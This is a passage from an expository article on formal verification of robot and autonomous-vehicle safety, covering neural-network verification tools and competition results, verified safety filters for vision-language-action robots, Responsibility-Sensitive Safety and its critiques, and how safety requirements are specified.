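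Proofs are possible for robots on streets and in homes, but the guarantees have to be weaker or more conditional. Assumptions can also fail for many robots at once, as they did when a power cut in San Francisco stalled Waymo's taxis.

### The data that would settle it

Accident reports alone cannot show how often assumptions fail, because most of these failures do no harm. Suppose one hard stop in 100 happens on a wet floor, one in 1,000 begins at the smallest permitted gap, and the robot hits something only when both happen together. If the two are unrelated, there will be an average of one collision in 100,000 stops, or one every 100 days at 1,000 stops a day. If wet floors and small gaps tend to coincide, as they might in a crowded railway station on a rainy morning, collisions will be more frequent.

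Researchers would need records from deployed robots that have a proved property and a published list of assumptions. For each assumption, the records should show how often the robot faced conditions that tested it, how often the assumption failed, and whether anyone was hurt. The public database of assumptions from Li and colleagues could serve as a first checklist. For every accident or near miss, investigators should also record whether the condition that failed was on the published list.

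That last entry matters most for the dispute. If most accidents involve conditions that exceeded their listed bounds, better measurements, wider margins and runtime monitors can reduce them, and supporters of proof are largely right. If most involve conditions that nobody listed, as with the pedestrian under the taxi, Smith and Koopman are right to put more weight on experience. The answer may well differ between a fenced warehouse and a city street, so accidents in the two settings should be recorded separately.

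Companies hold most of the information that such a study would need. In the public version of Exponent's report, parts of the description of how the Cruise car detected a collision and chose its response are blacked out. Outsiders would need those parts to work out what the design assumed.

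## Whether learned perception and control can be verified

Many of the assumptions in such records would be about neural networks. Driverless cars use them to recognise people and obstacles, and newer robots also use them to choose movements. Li and colleagues found that researchers rarely state what they assume about a network.

Some researchers want to replace these assumptions with proofs. Proof tools can now often show that a network gives the same answer when its input changes slightly, and sometimes that a small network keeps a modelled robot safe for several seconds. Critics reply that a robot also has to see what is in front of it, and that nobody knows how to state this requirement in a form a tool could check.

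### Every unit is on or off

A neural network consists of simple units. The most common kind, the ReLU, adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Each unit is therefore either on or off, and once we know which units are on, computing the network's output takes only linear arithmetic.

Suppose a network with two units sets a robot's speed v, in metres per second, from its distance d to an obstacle, in metres:

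v = ReLU(2d − 1) − ReLU(2d − 3)

To prove that the speed never exceeds 2 m/s at any distance from 0 to 3 m, a tool can examine four cases:

| First unit | Second unit | Distance | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0 to 0.5 m | 0 |
| on | off | 0.5 to 1.5 m | 2d − 1, so at most 2 |
| on | on | 1.5 to 3 m | (2d − 1) − (2d − 3) = 2 |
| off | on | impossible | none |

In each case the tool looks for a distance that satisfies the linear conditions and gives a speed above 2. There is none, so the property holds for every distance in the range.

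Each extra unit doubles the number of cases, so 300 units give about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Cleverer methods skip most of them, but none is likely to be fast on every network, because networks can encode logic puzzles. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the unit ReLU(y − x − z) outputs 1 when the condition "x or not-y or z" fails and 0 when it holds. Fractional inputs could also make this output 0 without being true or false, but they can be ruled out by requiring x − ReLU(2x − 1) to be zero, which happens only when x is 0 or 1. Adding up such terms gives a network whose outputs can all be zero only if the puzzle has a solution.

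A tool that quickly verified every network would therefore quickly solve every puzzle of this kind. A violation is also easy to confirm once someone supplies its pattern of on and off units. These two facts make the problem NP-complete, so no algorithm can be fast on every network unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt. This limit applies to the worst case. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a test set that encodes 100 such puzzles with up to 100 variables, and four tools solved them all.

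### Bounding first, then splitting

Most tools begin by calculating a range for each unit's output, layer by layer. In the example, 2d − 1 lies between −1 and 5, so the first unit outputs 0 to 5. The second outputs 0 to 3. Subtracting the ranges puts the speed between −3 and 5 m/s, which is correct but too loose to prove the limit of 2. The speed can't actually reach 5, because the first unit outputs 5 only when d = 3, and the second outputs 0 only when d is at most 1.5.

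Better tools bound each unit with a linear function of d. Over this range, the first unit is at most 5d/3 and the second is at least 5d/3 − 2.5. When the tool subtracts the second from the first, d cancels and the upper bound becomes 2.5 m/s.

That is still above 2, so the tool splits the range at 1.5 m, where the second unit switches on. Below 1.5 m, the second unit outputs zero and the first outputs at most 2. Above 1.5 m, both units are on and the speed is exactly 2. The proof needed two cases instead of four. The saving can be very large in bigger networks, because many units stay on or stay off throughout the range under study and need no split.

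This combination is called branch and bound. Given enough time, it can settle any question of this kind about a ReLU network. In practice tools have a time limit, and *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that the leading ones usually scale to large networks by running without a guarantee of reaching an answer.

### From ACAS Xu to 138 million parameters

The best-known early test case was ACAS Xu, a relative of the aircraft collision avoidance system whose tables Jeannin and colleagues checked. ACAS Xu uses 45 small neural networks to advise aircraft when to turn. Each network has 300 units in six layers, takes five numbers that describe the encounter, and scores five possible advisories. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

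Katz, Barrett and colleagues checked ten requirements on these networks in *Reluplex* (2017). One is that the network must not choose "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Their solver extended a standard method for linear constraints so that it split a unit into its two cases only when necessary. Some queries took days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools each answered all 186 queries with a limit of 116 seconds per query, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to the other 47. A counterexample is an encounter in which the network breaks the requirement, but the aircraft would not necessarily collide.

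The competition's main track had 3,373 queries. The winner, a tool called α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them. Its results on some of the sets closest to robotics and vision were:

| What the networks do | Parameters | Proved | Violated | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise aircraft when to turn (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Steer a taxiing aircraft from generated images | 203,000 | 59 | 1 | 0 |
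| Recognise indoor objects from a robot's camera | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Read traffic signs | 905,000 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Label photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Label photographs (small transformers) | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

A network's size poorly predicts how hard it is to verify. The tool settled every query about the largest network but left 77 unresolved for transformers a thousand times smaller, whose internal arithmetic is harder to bound. Difficulty also depends on the range of inputs.

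Most of the image queries test local robustness, which means that no small change to the pixels of a correctly labelled image alters the network's label. High accuracy does not imply robustness. The traffic-sign networks classified between 82% and 96% of German signs correctly, yet the tool found a change that altered the label in 36 of 45 queries and proved robustness in none.

Researchers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. One network in the competition sorts small pictures into ten classes and labels 83.5% of them correctly, while ordinary networks get well over 95% right. For 66.0% of the pictures, α,β-CROWN could prove that the label stays the same when every pixel changes by up to 2 brightness levels out of 255. For a similar network trained for changes of up to 8 levels, accuracy fell to 57.2% and the share of pictures with a proof fell to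 35.5%.

The tools can be wrong too. The organisers penalised eight of the 13 for incorrect answers or missing counterexamples, including the winner, which had one penalty. They can catch a false "proved" only if another tool finds a counterexample. On the transformer set, one entrant reported proofs for all 200 queries and α,β-CROWN reported 123, but the set's designers had already removed the queries with easy counterexamples. Many tools also assume exact arithmetic, whereas a robot's computer rounds numbers. The organisers hope eventually to require each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

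Progress is nevertheless fast. Two researchers wrote the second-place tool in two months with an AI coding assistant, and it received no penalties.

### When a network steers

A controller's output changes the robot's position, which changes the controller's next input. To prove that a robot stays safe, a tool has to follow this loop, and small errors in its bounds can build up.

Suppose the two-unit network drives the robot on a line, with a decision every 0.1 s, and the robot starts 1.4 to 1.5 m from the obstacle. The network sets a speed between 1.8 and 2.0 m/s, with lower speeds at shorter distances, so after one decision the robot is between 1.22 and 1.30 m from the obstacle. A tool that keeps only the ranges of distance and speed must also allow for the shortest distance combined with the highest speed, and the longest with the lowest, so it gets 1.20 to 1.32 m. After eight decisions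 its range is 43 cm wide, although the true range is less than 2 cm wide, and it includes distances under half a metre, which the robot never reaches.

Tools avoid much of this by using shapes that preserve the link between quantities. One such shape is the zonotope, which *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) defines as a centre plus a set of directions, each multiplied by its own number between −1 and 1. Here the distance is 1.45 + 0.05e and the speed is 1.9 + 0.1e, with the same number e in both. The next distance is then 1.26 + 0.04e, which gives exactly 1.22 to 1.30 m.

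An invariant gives an even stronger guarantee for this controller. When the distance d is between 0.5 and 1.5 m, each decision changes it to 0.8d + 0.1, which is at least 0.5 m. From farther away, the robot moves only 0.2 m per decision. A robot that starts at least 0.5 m from the obstacle therefore always stays at least that far away, provided that it obeys speed commands instantly and measures distance exactly.

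Real controllers rarely have such a convenient invariant. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe 12 test problems that four tools attempted in another competition. In one problem, a network with five layers of 20 units controls a car's speed when the car ahead suddenly slows down. The cars start 79 to 100 m apart. For five seconds, during which the network makes 50 decisions, the gap must stay above 10 m plus the distance the following car covers in 1.4 s. At that car's starting speed, the minimum gap is about 52 m. A proof would cover only those five seconds and those starting conditions, and it would assume that the distances and speeds given to the network are correct.

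Sasaki and colleagues write that very large networks cannot yet be verified, and that most verification research still examines networks in isolation from the machines they control. But engineers can at least state what a speed controller must do, because they know how to define distance, speed and time.

### No formula for a pedestrian

A complete specification for a pedestrian detector would have to define which of all possible images show a pedestrian. A formula over pixels that did this would itself be a perfect detector, so the network would be unnecessary. Engineers instead work from a set of labelled photographs, and each label gives the right answer only for its own photograph.

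Local robustness extends each image's label to nearly identical images. The indoor-camera queries in the competition, for example, allow for camera movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre, which a robot travelling at 2 m/s covers in five millionths of a second. Checking such a small region can expose a fragile network, but it leaves out nearly everything the robot will see.

Researchers have studied the problem closely with TaxiNet, a network that helps an aircraft follow the centre line of a runway or taxiway. It estimates the aircraft's sideways distance from the line and its heading error from a camera image, and a controller uses these estimates to steer. The requirement that the aircraft stay on the pavement is easy to write, but a description of all the images the camera could produce at each position is missing.

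One solution is to train a second network to generate the images. The taxiing controller in the 2026 competition works this way. Its generator takes the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. Researchers join the generator to the controller to form a single network with four inputs instead of thousands of pixels. They can then check whether its output stays close to a simple formula for every combination of the four. Nine tools settled all 60 queries, proving 59 and finding a counterexample to the other.

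These proofs apply to a real aircraft only if the generator can closely reproduce every image the aircraft's camera might take. Two numbers have to represent all the variation in light, weather and paint. If no setting of them produces snow or a fresh tyre mark across the line, the proof does not cover those conditions. A counterexample may also come from an unrealistic generated image. In a related set of 21 queries, a network had to recover the distance to a car from generated images, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 12. Someone would have to look at the images to tell whether the fault was in the generator or the network estimating distance.

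Another approach models the network's mistakes instead of the images. Suppose TaxiNet puts the aircraft on the wrong side of the centre line in 20 of 1,000 test images. The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the true error rate is about 1.2% to 3.1%. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe uncertain Markov models, which allow for uncertainty in probabilities estimated from data. A tool can use such a model to compute the chance of leaving the runway at the worst error rate in the interval. The result assumes that the test images are typical of later ones and that errors depend only on what the model includes. If a long shadow misleads the network in image after image, a model that treats errors as independent will be too optimistic, as it was for the table-leg robot.

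Conformal prediction uses past errors to bound future ones. Engineers could run TaxiNet on 99 journeys for which they know the aircraft's true position, and record the largest error in each. If the next journey takes place under the same conditions, its largest error is equally likely to hold any rank among the 100. The chance that it exceeds all the others is therefore at most 1%. More generally, for n journeys and an acceptable failure rate α, the bound is the k-th smallest recorded error, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. Engineers can then prove that the aircraft stays on the runway whenever the error is within the bound.

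The method needs no theory of images and works for a network of any size. But it assumes what Li and colleagues call "no distribution shift", meaning that the robot's later observations follow the same pattern as the data used for calibration. Calibrating on 99 journeys in sunshine therefore gives no bound for journeys in snow. The guarantee is also an average over all journeys. If one journey in ten is wet, a bound that always holds in the dry but fails on half the wet journeys still holds on 95% of journeys. A bound for single images is far weaker than one for whole journeys, because at ten images a second, a 95% bound allows the error to exceed it once every two seconds on average.

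All three approaches replace the missing specification with an assumption about data. For an aircraft on a known runway, engineers may be able to collect enough images to make the assumption plausible. A delivery robot in a city would need images covering every street, season and kind of clothing.

### Robots that run on large models

Companies are building robots around vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and instructions in words into movements. Suppose such a robot packs car parts with 96% success in a factory trial. That rate, measured on one task, does not guarantee that the robot will pack the next part correctly or perform as well in another factory. The rate alone also does not show whether a failure was a dropped part or a struck worker.

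Nobody can yet verify such a model as a whole. The instruction alone can take about 10⁴⁷ forms if it is ten word fragments long and the vocabulary has 50,000 fragments. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a tool that treats the model as a black box may have to try all of them, so verification is feasible only if engineers restrict the inputs to a set with a simple structure. Tools that analyse the model's internal workings are also limited. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports certified bounds for individual attention layers of GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters.

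Researchers have therefore tried to design robots so that they need to verify only a small part. In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026), a large model interprets the camera images and the instruction, then passes a short list of numbers, each between −1 and 1, to a small network with two layers of 32 units. The small network uses these numbers and readings from a laser scanner or position sensor to choose the action. A verifier looks for regions of sensor readings where the small network never chooses a forbidden action whatever numbers it receives, even if the large model hallucinates. Outside those regions, a runtime monitor checks each action and replaces unsafe ones.

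In simulated indoor driving with an off-the-shelf vision-language-action model, the verifier certified 91.2% of the small network's possible inputs. Turning on the monitor cut violations from 2.7% to zero but also lowered the success rate from 80.1% to 68.2%. On a real robot with a similar design, the certified share was 77.1%. With the monitor on, the robot succeeded in 61.1% of 18 runs and had no collisions. With it off, the robot succeeded equally often but collided in 27.8% of runs.

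This is probably the most promising result so far for robots of this kind, although "certified" means less here than in the ACAS Xu proofs because the verifier works by sampling. For the real robot, it gives 97.6% confidence that at most 0.5% of the certified region is unsafe, but the robot might spend more than 0.5% of its time in that unsafe part. Eighteen runs without a collision are also compatible with a true collision rate of up to 15%.

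The sensors limit the result further. In the simulated indoor task, the scanner has 11 rays across 180 degrees, so neighbouring rays are about 31 cm apart at a distance of 1 m, and a chair leg could fit between them. Corsi and colleagues assume well-calibrated sensors and exclude dangers that the robot has to recognise from images, such as putting a glass cup near the edge of a table.

Another approach is to check the plan. Quartey (2026), in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, uses large models to translate an instruction into explicit constraints, which a planner can work with and a person can inspect. "Take the book to the sofa without going through the kitchen" might become

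F(book on sofa) ∧ G ¬(robot in kitchen)

A model checker can reject any plan that breaks this formula. However, the check depends on the translation and on learned vision to identify the book and where the kitchen begins. Quartey therefore describes robots whose behaviour people can assess under the assumptions of the robots' models. In one part of the thesis, Quartey trains skills that predict their own effects, so the robot can monitor its progress and replan after a failure.

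In *LEAP*, Fan, Hu and colleagues (2026) have a language model write the specification as well. For a task such as picking up a mug, the model describes all the valid actions in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, using a shared library of physical laws. The system chooses one action and checks it against that description before the robot moves, so a wrong movement can be caught before it does any damage. But the check covers only what the description states. If the model leaves out the fact that the mug is full of hot coffee, a path that tips it sideways can pass.

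### Learning inside a proof

Some robots keep learning after deployment, so a proof about the original network may not apply once the network changes. One approach is to prove which actions are safe and let the robot learn only among those. The ground-robot theorem already allows this, with a runtime monitor to block any action outside the proved limits.

The protection disappears if the model of the world is wrong. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) addresses this by giving the robot several models, each with its own safety proof. The robot discards any model that an observation contradicts, and it may take an action only if every remaining model permits it. It can also choose actions that help rule models out, because having fewer models usually leaves it more freedom to act.

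Suppose a robot has two models of its braking, one with a deceleration of 2 m/s² and another, for a wet floor, with 1 m/s². At a speed of 2 m/s, the robot must at first keep the larger gap of 2.41 m, which the wet-floor model requires. It then brakes for a tenth of a second. The wet-floor model predicts that its speed will fall to 1.9 m/s, so if the speed falls to 1.8 m/s instead, the robot can rule out that model and keep a gap of 1.31 m.

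Fulton and Platzer build the set by pairing each change to a model with a matching change to its proof. An engineer who expects a particular deviation, such as an extra force on the robot, can add it to the equations and obtain a new controller and a new proof.

The method protects a robot that does not know which of several modelled conditions it faces, but the guarantee assumes that one of the models is right and stays right. On ice, where the brakes might slow the robot at only 0.5 m/s², both models are wrong, and the robot would detect this only when it braked, perhaps too late to stop. The guarantee can also fail when the floor changes. If the robot discards the wet-floor model in a dry corridor and then reaches a puddle, it no longer has the model it needs.

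### What would settle the dispute

Optimists can point out that in nine years verification tools went from struggling with networks of 300 units to settling queries about networks with 138 million parameters. They can add that engineers don't need to verify a whole vision-language-action model if a small, verified component controls the motors. Many serious accidents are collisions with solid objects, which a range sensor can detect without recognising them. On this view, engineers can prove the most important safety properties without understanding the large model.

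Pessimists can accept all of these results. The largest networks in the competition passed tests involving tiny changes to single images, but passing doesn't show that a network perceives its surroundings correctly. Faster tools still can't verify behaviour that no one has specified. A filter based on distance can't distinguish a child from a cardboard box or detect that a cup is hot, and robots in homes will need to make such distinctions all the time.

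At present the optimists have the better case on control and the pessimists on perception. Two kinds of evidence could change that. The first is whether bounds on perception errors hold in new places. Engineers could publish a 99% bound on the error over a whole journey, then run the robot on 1,000 journeys at sites and in seasons that contributed no data. If the bound holds, about ten journeys should exceed it. If the number stays near ten at one new site after another, proofs can reasonably rely on such bounds. If it is closer to a hundred, the method works only where engineers have already collected data.

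The second is what kind of harm robots with verified filters still cause. Investigators could sort injuries and near misses by whether the sensors that feed the filter could have detected the danger. If the sensors nearly always could have, better sensors and tighter proofs would prevent most of the harm, even with an unverified model controlling the task. If preventing most of the harm depends on recognising what an object is or what a person is about to do, the filter protects against the smaller part of the risk. The pedestrian under the Cruise taxi would support the pessimists' view, because the car's scanners could detect almost none of her by the time it hit her.

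## Whether "safe" can be written down

Nobody has an exact formula for what a pedestrian looks like. The requirement that a robot never hits one seems easy to write, as G(no collision), but no robot that shares space with others can guarantee it. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) give the example of a car on a busy motorway with other cars on every side. If the others close in, nothing the car does can prevent a crash. It can avoid that position only by staying in the car park, where another car could still hit it.

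A provable safety property therefore needs a condition about what others do, and that condition determines who is at fault for any remaining collisions. Mitsch and colleagues openly accept this, counting their robot as safe if it can never be to blame for a collision.

### Who is at fault when the robot has stopped

Passive safety, the property behind the 3.03 m gap, allows collisions only while the robot is at rest. A robot can satisfy it by braking to a halt right in front of a cyclist who has no time to react. Passive friendly safety rules this out by requiring the robot to stop far enough away for the other party to stop too. If others move at up to V, react within τ seconds and brake at b₀ or harder, the gap grows by

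V²/(2b₀) + τV

Suppose a person walking at 1.5 m/s reacts within half a second and slows down at 1.5 m/s². They travel 0.75 m while reacting and 0.75 m while braking, so the robot needs 4.53 m instead of 3.03 m. The proof must show that every possible run of the robot is safe, but for the person it need only show one possible run in which they stop in time. Under this definition, a person who could have stopped but didn't is to blame for the collision.

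Passive orientation safety applies to robots with a limited field of view. The robot is responsible for anything within that field, and it must be able to stop before it leaves the area it could see when it chose its path. If something outside that area runs into it, the other party is at fault. On an arc of radius r with a viewing angle γ (in radians), the distance γr must exceed the robot's stopping distance, including the distance it travels during its reaction time. A robot that needs 1.31 m to stop and has a 60-degree view must not turn on an arc with a radius below 1.25 m. With a 180-degree view, the minimum radius is 0.42 m.

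| Property | What the robot assumes about others | Who can still get hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Passive safety | They stay below a top speed | Anyone who runs into the stopped robot, even with no chance to avoid it |
| Passive friendly safety | They also react and brake at least as well as stated | People who are slower, distracted or on a slippery floor |
| Passive orientation safety | They stay below a top speed, and those it cannot see keep out of its way | People who approach from outside its view |

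Mitsch and colleagues recommend passive orientation safety for structured spaces such as roads with lanes, where others can easily tell where the robot is going and what its sensors cover. Warehouse staff can learn which side of a robot is blind, but a toddler in a shopping centre can't. A manufacturer that fits a narrower sensor passes more of the risk to that toddler without breaking the specification. Two robots with narrow forward sensors could also collide when their paths cross, with neither at fault by its own definition.

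### The duty of care as a formula

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues work for Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology. Their proposal, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), tries to write down the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. They wanted an interpretation that agrees with human judgement, lets a car drive normally and can be checked by proof. It formalises five rules:

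1. Do not hit the car in front.
2. Do not move into another lane without leaving enough room.
3. Do not insist on right of way when someone is already in your path.
4. Take extra care where your view is blocked.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing another, you must.

For the first rule, they calculate how much room a car needs if the one in front brakes hard. The rear car, at speed v_r, may accelerate at up to a for the response time ρ, and then brakes at b_r or harder. The front car, at speed v_f, brakes at no more than b_f. The gap must be at least

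v_r·ρ + aρ²/2 + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_r) − v_f²/(2b_f)

or zero if this is negative. The first three terms are the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last is the distance the front car covers while stopping.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, the response time is 0.5 s, the rear car accelerates at up to 2 m/s² and the front car brakes at up to 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.25 m before it brakes and reaches 21 m/s. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 55.1 m. The front car stops in 25 m, so the gap must be 40.4 m. If we assume that the rear car brakes at 6 m/s², the answer drops to 22.0 m. The choice of numbers also determines how much traffic a road can carry, here for cars 4.5 m long:

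| Assumption | Gap | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² | 22.0 m | 2,700 |
| Rear car brakes at 4 m/s² | 40.4 m | 1,600 |
| As above, but it responds in 1 s | 56.5 m | 1,200 |
| Rear car brakes at 4 m/s², and the front car can stop dead | 65.4 m | 1,000 |
| Rear car brakes at 1 m/s², as on ice | 205.8 m | 340 |

A car that keeps a gap of 22.0 m but can brake at only 4 m/s² would hit the stopped car in front at about 12 m/s.

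Under RSS, a situation is dangerous when two cars are too close both along the road and across it. Each car must then make a "proper response", such as braking after the response time, and a car that does not is responsible for any crash that follows. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that no crashes happen if everyone responds properly. In *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, an introduction to the method's logic, Hasuo (2022) calls a world without accidents unrealistic because not all human drivers will follow the rules. Hasuo still sees a benefit for manufacturers, who would know in advance which accidents they are responsible for.

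RSS can also define when a supervisor switches controllers. In *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023), a simple controller carries out the proper response whenever the main controller lets the gap become too small.

### Objections to Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019), which Intel funded while it owned Mobileye, reports that the formula can fail when the rear car has the better brakes. Suppose the rear car is moving at 25 m/s and brakes at 8 m/s², while the car in front is moving at 20 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s². With the same response time and acceleration as before, the formula gives a gap of 5 m, the difference between the two stopping distances. But the rear car gains 11.25 m on the front car before their speeds match. The cars would therefore collide while both are moving, which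 the formula misses because it compares only where they would stop.

The original proof is correct because it assumes that the front car can brake harder than the rear car is guaranteed to. Koopman and colleagues added a second formula for when it cannot. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later described a computer-checked proof, in KeYmaera X, that the rule for following another car prevents collisions. It also described a way to feed counterexamples from simulation back into the model.

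A harder problem is that the braking ability of the car in front is unknown, as is the exact grip of a car's own tyres. Koopman and colleagues calculate that at 25 m/s a car on ice may need to stay 727 m behind one on a good surface. If both cars have good brakes and a good surface, 40.5 m can be enough. They propose dividing the operating domain into many smaller ones, such as "dry and flat" or "possible ice", and proving a separate distance for each. The car then has to detect which domain it is in.

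The formula also leaves out a front car that stops faster than any brakes could stop it, for example because it hits a fallen boulder. Hasuo compares such exclusions to an act of God, giving the example of a comet striking the car in front. Collisions with lorries are harder to leave out because they do happen, and when the front car hits one, the car behind needs 65.4 m in our example instead of 40.4 m.

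The treatment of pedestrians shows most clearly what a definition of safety based on blame leaves out. Suppose a pedestrian waits at a red light while a car approaches on green. Under RSS the car may drive at normal speed. If the pedestrian steps out while the car still has room to stop, it must brake. If they step out later and the car hits them, the car "is not responsible". Most courts might agree, but many human drivers would have slowed down on seeing a child at the kerb. The fifth rule of RSS requires a car to avoid a crash whenever it safely can, even if someone else caused the danger, but it applies only once the situation has become dangerous, when it may be too late to avoid a crash.

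Blame can also depend on which model of a careful driver one uses. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) replays simulated conflicts with a reference driver's response in place of the tested car's. It uses three reference drivers, including RSS and a braking model based on a United Nations regulation, to check that its verdicts do not depend on any single one.

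### Who decides what is foreseeable

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set the numbers in RSS, because the numbers determine what each driver may expect of the others. So far the IEEE, a professional body for engineers that also publishes technical standards, has done much of this work. Its standard 2846, from 2022, lists the minimum assumptions about other road users that developers must consider in models used for safety. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) illustrates the idea with the question of whether a driver should allow for the chance that a pedestrian beside the road will jump sideways into traffic at any moment, or only for what experience makes reasonably foreseeable.

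An amendment in May 2026 added scenarios and types of road user, and a companion document from 2025 explains how to find suitable values for the assumptions. IEEE's *WG*, the working group's web page, states that the standard does not cover errors in perception and prediction, and that following it does not guarantee a safe system. The standard can therefore keep a developer from overlooking the possibility that the car in front brakes, but the vehicle may still fail to detect that car.

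According to a status report by IEEE (2026), the group's eight voting members are all companies, including Waymo, Zoox, Nvidia and Uber. Regulators occasionally attend as observers. These companies know the most about how road users behave, but they benefit if the list of foreseeable behaviour is short. Pedestrians and cyclists, who bear the risk of whatever the list omits, have no vote.

### The robot that never moves

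A robot that stays in its charging dock satisfies static safety, passive safety and most other safety properties. A specification therefore also needs a liveness property, which Mitsch and colleagues found harder to state and prove. If people may do anything, they can keep stepping into the robot's path, and no controller can guarantee that the robot will reach its destination.

In the simplest case, nobody else is present and the robot has to stop within a region around a waypoint. If it approaches at speed v, decides every ε seconds and brakes at b, the region must be wider than vε + v²/(2b). With decisions every 0.1 s, braking at 2 m/s² and an approach speed of 1 m/s, the width must be more than 35 cm. A robot that starts from rest 10 m from the region and accelerates at up to 1 m/s² is certain to stop inside it within about 11.6 s. At an approach speed of 0.5 m/s, the region can shrink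 to just over 11 cm, but the guaranteed time rises to 20.9 s.

To prove that the robot can get across an intersection, Mitsch and colleagues have to assume that the other vehicle never drops below some minimum speed. If that vehicle is 20 m from the crossing point and might move at only 0.5 m/s, the robot may have to wait 40 s. With a minimum speed of zero, the wait has no limit, because the vehicle could stop in the intersection. The proof also considers only one other vehicle. A steady stream of pedestrians could hold up a real robot for hours, even if each of them walks briskly without stopping.

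Caution towards others slows a robot down, and more cautious assumptions usually slow it further. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues discuss an extreme reading of the duty of care, under which a car may change lanes only if nobody else has to adjust their speed. This reading is valid, but in dense traffic the car would never change lanes and would block the road for everyone behind it.

### Courtesy, proportion and ethics

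That example shows why courtesy is hard to formalise. A courteous driver sometimes makes others slow down a little, and knows when that is acceptable. Engineers could require that no lane change forces another car to brake harder than, say, 1 m/s². This rule is precise enough for a tool to check, but it is wrong when a lane is closing and drivers are taking turns. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which translates the rules of RSS into a logic of obligations and permissions, describes the line between assertive and aggressive driving as social, since it depends on what a particular society accepts.

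Another difficulty is specifying caution that is proportionate to risk. Koopman and colleagues observe that if cars treated every parked vehicle as hiding a child about to run out, traffic would stop. Drivers slow down more near a playground, and much more when a ball rolls into the road. A worst-case property can't express these degrees of caution because it either includes the hidden child or leaves it out. A probabilistic specification can, but someone then has to decide what chance of hitting a child is acceptable for a shorter journey. In *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), experts consistently stressed reducing risk, but several also discussed balancing it against efficiency.

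Engineers can verify that a robot follows an ethical rule once someone has chosen the rule. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) studies a robot that may break its rule against collisions to stop a person from falling into a hole. Before each move, a program called a consequence engine predicts the outcome of every available action. It selects the actions that are best for humans, and then, from those, the ones that are best for the robot.

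In one test, the researchers checked the engine separately from any particular surroundings, using four actions that could each have any combination of four bad outcomes, a total of 65,536 cases. The model checker AJPF proved that whenever the engine selects an action that it predicts will leave a human in the hole, it predicts the same outcome for every other action.

Another test put the robot and two humans on a grid of 25 squares with a hole in the middle. AJPF could not prove that nobody falls in, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person in danger. It did prove that the robot saves a person whenever it believes that the person is in danger and that it has a safe path to them. PRISM calculated that the first human never falls in and the second falls in 71.9% of the time.

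That figure is high because the robot, pursuing its own goal, first moves to a far corner, the nearest safe square to its destination. From there it often cannot reach the second human. The engine permits this move because it predicts only one action ahead and finds no harm to anyone at that point. The robot therefore usually arrives too late, even though it follows its verified ethical priorities at every step.

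Dennis and colleagues list other limits. The engine treats an outcome as equally bad in every context, and it cannot generally put humans first while treating the robot's destruction as worse than a trivial inconvenience to a human. People also have to supply the priorities, and the proof shows only that the program follows them, not that they are right.

### Requirements in structured English

Many specification faults are more ordinary than this. The team behind the table-leg robot found that the same sentence could be interpreted differently in a model checker, in a simulator and by an observer. Structured requirement languages are meant to expose such differences early. The best known in robotics is the one used in NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET). An engineer writes each requirement in restricted English, with separate fields for the situation in which it applies, the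 condition that triggers it, the component responsible, the timing and the required response. FRET translates the sentence into temporal logic and explains it in words and diagrams.

The inspection robot in *Safe-ROS* began with the requirement that it "shall maintain a safe distance from obstacles". This has no distance, no timing and no action. The rule that replaced it, to stop immediately within 5 cm of an obstacle, still has two readings:

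- G(close → stopped): the robot stays still for as long as the obstacle is close.
- G(just became close → stopped): the robot must stop when the obstacle comes within 5 cm, but may start again a moment later.

The second reading lets the robot creep forward into the obstacle. The first can trap it, because a robot that has stopped 4 cm from a wall is not allowed to back away. Suppose the robot must also return to the door within ten minutes. If someone leaves a barrel beside the robot, no controller can satisfy both requirements. FRET can check for such conflicts with a realisability check, which tests whether any controller could meet all the requirements whatever happens around it. To find this conflict, the user would also need to specify that a stopped robot stays where it is.

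Such tools catch missing timing, ambiguous triggers and contradictions, but they cannot determine whether 5 cm is enough or detect that nobody wrote a requirement about radiation.

### What would count as good enough

People who favour proof would accept a specification that defines the collisions the robot must prevent, gives a number for every assumption about how others behave, and includes a liveness property that a robot would fail if it never left its dock. They do not need the specification to capture everything people mean by "safe", because they prefer a partial definition that anyone can read and dispute to a complete one that exists only in a driver's intuition.

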